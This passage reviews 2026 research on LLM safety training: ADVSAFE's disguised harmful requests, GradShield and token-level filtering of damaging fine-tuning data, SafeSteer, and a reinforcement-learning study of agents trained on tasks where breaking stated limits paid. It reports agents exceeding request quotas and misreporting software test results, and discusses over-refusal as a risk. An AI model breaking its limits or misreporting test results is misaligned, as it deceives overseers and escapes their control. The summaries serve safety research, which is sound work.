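In *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment*, Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026) taught models what makes a particular request unsafe. Their method, ADVSAFE, started with 1,000 harmful requests from STAR-1, an existing safety dataset. A language model disguised each request, revising it until DeepSeek-V3.2, a strong open model, gave a harmful answer. DeepSeek then explained what the user really wanted, how the wording hid it and why a model should refuse, and wrote a refusal. The researchers fine-tuned smaller reasoning models on these 1,000 examples.

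The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1. The unsafe response rate is the average over four sets of harmful prompts, and general ability is the average accuracy on five tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge.

| Safety training | Unsafe responses | General ability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 66.7% | 64.7% |
| 1,000 fixed refusals | 27.4% | 59.9% |
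| STAR-1, with its original explanations | 46.9% | 57.4% |
| 1,000 explanations written by the model itself | 31.3% | 62.3% |
| ADVSAFE | 6.7% | 65.2% |

Explanations alone don't guarantee better safety, since two of the sets with explanations did worse than fixed refusals. Further experiments help separate the effects of ADVSAFE's explanations and its disguised requests. Pairing the disguised requests with only the final refusals gave an unsafe response rate of 62.6%. Leaving out any one of the three parts of the explanation gave rates between 30% and 34%. With full explanations of the original, undisguised requests, the rate was about 21%.

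Comparing against the 62.6% probably overstates the value of explanations. These models reason before they answer, and an example with only a final refusal gives them no practice in reasoning about harm. The fixed refusals in the table, which include a short standard thought, worked far better. Compared with those, explanations for undisguised requests lowered the rate by only about 6 points, and disguising the requests lowered it by another 14, so the harder examples may have mattered more than the explanations.

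Shen and colleagues also tested four kinds of attack that were not used to make the training data. ADVSAFE cut the unsafe response rate from between 30% and 43% to at most 1.25%. They compared methods on only one of these attacks, where fixed refusals cut the rate to 3.75% and ADVSAFE cut it to 1.25%. If the test used all 400 prompts in HarmBench, that is 15 unsafe responses against 5, so fixed refusals carried over nearly as well.

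These figures are hard to reconcile with the main results. In the main test, the ADVSAFE model gave unsafe responses to 14.25% of HarmBench prompts, apparently without any attack. An attack should raise that rate, but the figures here are lower, so the researchers may have scored the two tests differently.

The benefit also varied between models and tests. After ADVSAFE training, a Llama-based model with 8 billion parameters gave no unsafe responses on AdvBench but answered 34.8% of HarmBench prompts unsafely. Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 0.6B both became much safer. The 4B model lost at most 2 points on any ability test, but the 0.6B model's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 72.9% to 62.5%.

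The main results leave out over-refusal. This is a serious gap because all 1,000 examples end in a refusal, and other models trained on safety examples without harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones often refused harmless prompts. But ADVSAFE's explanations might limit over-refusal, as Kim and Kim's explanations without a stock apology did.

### Removing the training examples that do damage

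Even a model whose safety carries over well may lose it when someone fine-tunes it again. Changing the prompt template or adding safety examples in the style of the new data can help. Another approach is to find the parts of the new data that weaken safety and leave them out.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, estimate how much damage each training example would do. Let S be the model's preference for opening its response to a harmful request with "I", as in "I cannot", over opening with "Sure". If g is the gradient that the example contributes to training and η is the learning rate, one step on that example changes S by about

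−η (g · ∇S),

where ∇S is the gradient of S. A large positive g · ∇S therefore marks an example that pushes the model from refusing towards complying. GradShield removes the examples with the highest scores and sets the cutoff from how the scores are distributed.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 1,000 harmless dialogue summaries mixed with 100 damaging examples, which were openly harmful in one version and looked harmless in the other. The table shows unsafe response rates after fine-tuning.

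| Protection | Openly harmful examples | Harmless-looking examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 98% | 75% |
| OpenAI's content filter | 75% | 29% |
| Llama Guard as a filter | 7% | 53% |
| Added safety examples | 93% | 8% |
| GradShield | 1% | 1% |

GradShield was the only method that worked against both harmless-looking and openly harmful examples. Adding safety examples, as Bianchi and colleagues proposed, did well against the harmless-looking data but hardly helped against the openly harmful data. The model learned to summarise about equally well in every case.

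When 90% of the training data were harmful, the unsafe response rate was still 25% after two rounds of filtering.

GradShield is meant for companies that fine-tune models for customers, and it filters the data only if the fine-tuned model fails a safety test. This saves computing, but the protection then depends on the test covering the right prompts. A company that tested only with AdvBench would have released Lyu and colleagues' maths model without filtering its data, even though the model gave unsafe answers to requests written like arithmetic problems.

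The score also depends only on the first word of a response. This suits models with shallow safety training, but the score could miss an example that makes the model less safe in some other way. Hu and colleagues did not test GradShield on a kind of harm absent from their safety test, and they explicitly exclude encoded requests and hidden triggers that such a test would miss.

### Leaving out single tokens

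Discarding a whole example also loses whatever was useful in it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, try to avoid this by discarding only some of its tokens. Their method has four steps:

1. Make two copies of the chat model. Fine-tune one on harmful conversations and the other on good examples of the intended task.
2. Take each token in the responses of the new training data, and find how probable each copy considers it, given the text before it. The token's score is ln(probability under the harmful copy) − ln(probability under the useful copy).
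3. Rank the tokens of the whole dataset by score and mark the top 10%.
4. Fine-tune the original chat model on the data. The marked tokens stay in the text as context, but the model gets no training to predict them.

If a token has a probability of 0.20 under the harmful copy and 0.02 under the useful one, its score is ln(0.20 / 0.02), or about 2.3, so the method will probably drop it. If the probabilities are reversed, the score is about −2.3 and the method keeps the token.

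Ranking tokens across the whole dataset matters because harmful examples contain many more high-scoring tokens than harmless ones. When the researchers instead dropped the same share of tokens from every example, the model was much less safe. They also tried ignoring the first five tokens of each response, where most of the damage would be expected if safety training is shallow. This made the model safer than ordinary fine-tuning did, but worse at the task, because some answers are only a few words long.

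Most of the tests used a dataset of about 112,000 examples, a fifth of them openly harmful. GPT-4o compared responses from a Llama 3 8B model fine-tuned on a selection of these examples with responses from one fine-tuned on all of them. It preferred the selectively trained model's responses in 88% to 89% of comparisons on harmful requests and 68% on ordinary tasks.

The advantage was much smaller on data without openly harmful examples. GPT-4o rated the selectively trained model's responses to harmful requests better in only 56% to 58% of comparisons (50% would mean no difference). The method therefore seems better at cleaning data that contains harmful examples than at preventing the damage from benign fine-tuning.

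To test token selection on an unseen harm, the researchers trained the harmful copy on data without privacy violations, then added examples of privacy violations to the fine-tuning data. On the 330 harmful requests collected by Qi's team, the unsafe response rate was 87.6% with ordinary fine-tuning and 53.0% with token selection. The drop was smaller on the study's other safety test, from 94.7% to 77.2%.

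GPT-4o still chose the protected model's responses in about 90% of comparisons, about as often as when the harmful copy was trained on more kinds of harm. But a model can win nearly every comparison with a very unsafe model and still be unsafe itself. The win rates suggest that token selection carried over to the new category, though the protection seems weak given the rate of unsafe responses. Both tests cover many kinds of harm, so neither isolates requests about privacy.

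The unsafe response rates may be overstated, however, because the researchers seem to have counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as unsafe, and some of the refusals they print contain no such phrase. In one, the model calls an adult who asks about poisoning food "little one" and suggests colouring pictures instead. Average harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5 fell from 4.17 to 2.40 on the first test and from 3.01 to 2.48 on the second, so both scores remained well above the minimum. The researchers report that over-refusal was comparable to that of other protections.

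### Correcting only a few words

*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) trains a finished chat model without needing to inspect any later fine-tuning data. It first strengthens the refusal direction in a copy of the model, which then refuses even harmless requests. It then selects the 50 tokens whose probability this change raises most consistently, such as "illegal" and "harmful". The original model writes responses to 100 harmful requests, and training moves its probabilities towards the copy's for those 50 tokens only.

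Restricting the training in this way protects general quality. Models trained on all tokens did worse in mathematics and coding.

The table gives average unsafe response rates on seven sets of harmful requests, six of which come from different collections than the training requests.

| Model | Unsafe, before | Unsafe, after | General ability, before | General ability, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
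| Qwen3 4B | 2.9% | 0.9% | 71.7 | 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.6% | 1.5% | 68.9 | 69.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.3% | 4.1% | 63.6 | 62.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.8% | 3.5% | 63.6 | 63.2 |

On SORRY-Bench, the hardest of the seven, Qwen2.5's unsafe response rate fell from 19.3% to 7.3%, but Llama 3's fell only from 17.3% to 17.1%. The researchers used a learning rate ten times lower for the Llama models, which may explain part of the difference. All four models were official chat models that already refused most of the requests, so the results don't show whether SafeSteer could restore safety after fine-tuning has damaged it.

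A poor choice of tokens can also make a model less safe. When the researchers chose tokens using responses from the ordinary Llama 3 model instead of the teacher, they got mostly paragraph breaks. After training, the model's unsafe response rate on one benchmark rose from 1% to 75%.

A teacher that refuses everything might also make the trained models refuse harmless prompts, which the main results do not measure. The models' internal activity on 300 general-purpose prompts barely changed after training, but such prompts seldom resemble harmful ones.

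### Learning to respect a limit

Reinforcement learning can make either restraint or rule-breaking carry over to new situations. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* gave Qwen3.5 4B agent tasks in which breaking a stated rule earned more than any permitted strategy. In one task, the agent had to complete jobs using a limited number of requests to an outside service, but the software didn't enforce the limit.

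Before training, the model completed the task without breaking the rule in 73% of attempts. Training that rewarded only the work lowered this to 25%. A second version of the training used

reward = value of the work − 1 if the agent broke a rule at any point,

and raised the figure to 92%. Such a penalty makes obedience the best strategy only if it is larger than the extra reward from breaking the rule.

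Across new wordings and different limits, the model trained with the penalty broke the limit profitably in 1 of 288 attempts, compared with 135 for the model trained on work alone and 10 for the original model. When each account had its own limit, a setup that was not in its training, the model trained with the penalty broke a limit in 16% of attempts, compared with 81% for the model trained on work alone and 34% for the original.

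When the overall limit was higher, the model used the extra allowance lawfully in 94 of 96 attempts, compared with 52 for the original model. This is roughly what low over-refusal would look like in an agent. The model also did more useful work than the original.

In a harder test with a different kind of rule, the agent had to release a finished product with a valid test report and approval. The owner changed the requirements while the agent was working, so an old report or approval could become invalid even though the product was still correct. The table shows how often each model finished without breaking a rule. The last row combines these changing requirements with limits on using an outside company.

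| Task | Original model | Trained on work alone | Trained with penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changing requirements | 67% | 53% | 89% |
| Same rules, warehouse | 77% | 52% | 88% |
| Same rules, finance | 56% | 33% | 83% |
| Same rules, manufacturing | 58% | 35% | 83% |
| Same rules, public services | 27% | 33% | 46% |
| Changing requirements and limits together | 42% | 45% | 56% |

The penalty helped in every row, but much less when the requirements were combined. Each model made 64 attempts at the combined task, so a difference of 11 or 14 points there could be due to chance. An earlier test, with only 16 attempts per model, showed a much larger gain over training on work alone, from 8 safe completions to 13. The public services version followed the same rules as the other settings, yet the trained model still failed more than half the time, so a change of setting alone can weaken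 the transfer.

Transfer was weaker still between unrelated kinds of rule. In another experiment, the model was trained with a penalty for misreporting the results of software tests, then tested on whether it kept within a spending limit. On new tasks it broke the limit in 39 of 62 attempts, as often as the original model. A model trained on the work alone, without the penalty, broke it in 46. The penalty had kept training from making the model worse, but had not taught it to respect limits in general.

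In all these tasks, the rules are explicit and a program can check whether the agent has broken them. A chat model often has to infer that a request is harmful, and training it requires a person or a model to judge its responses. An agent's success at following explicit rules is therefore only indirect evidence about whether a chat model will refuse harmful requests.

Rule-breaking was also hard to remove once the model had learned it. After further training with the penalty, a model that already exceeded its limits still broke the limit on outside requests in 34 of 48 attempts, compared with 44 after further training without the penalty.
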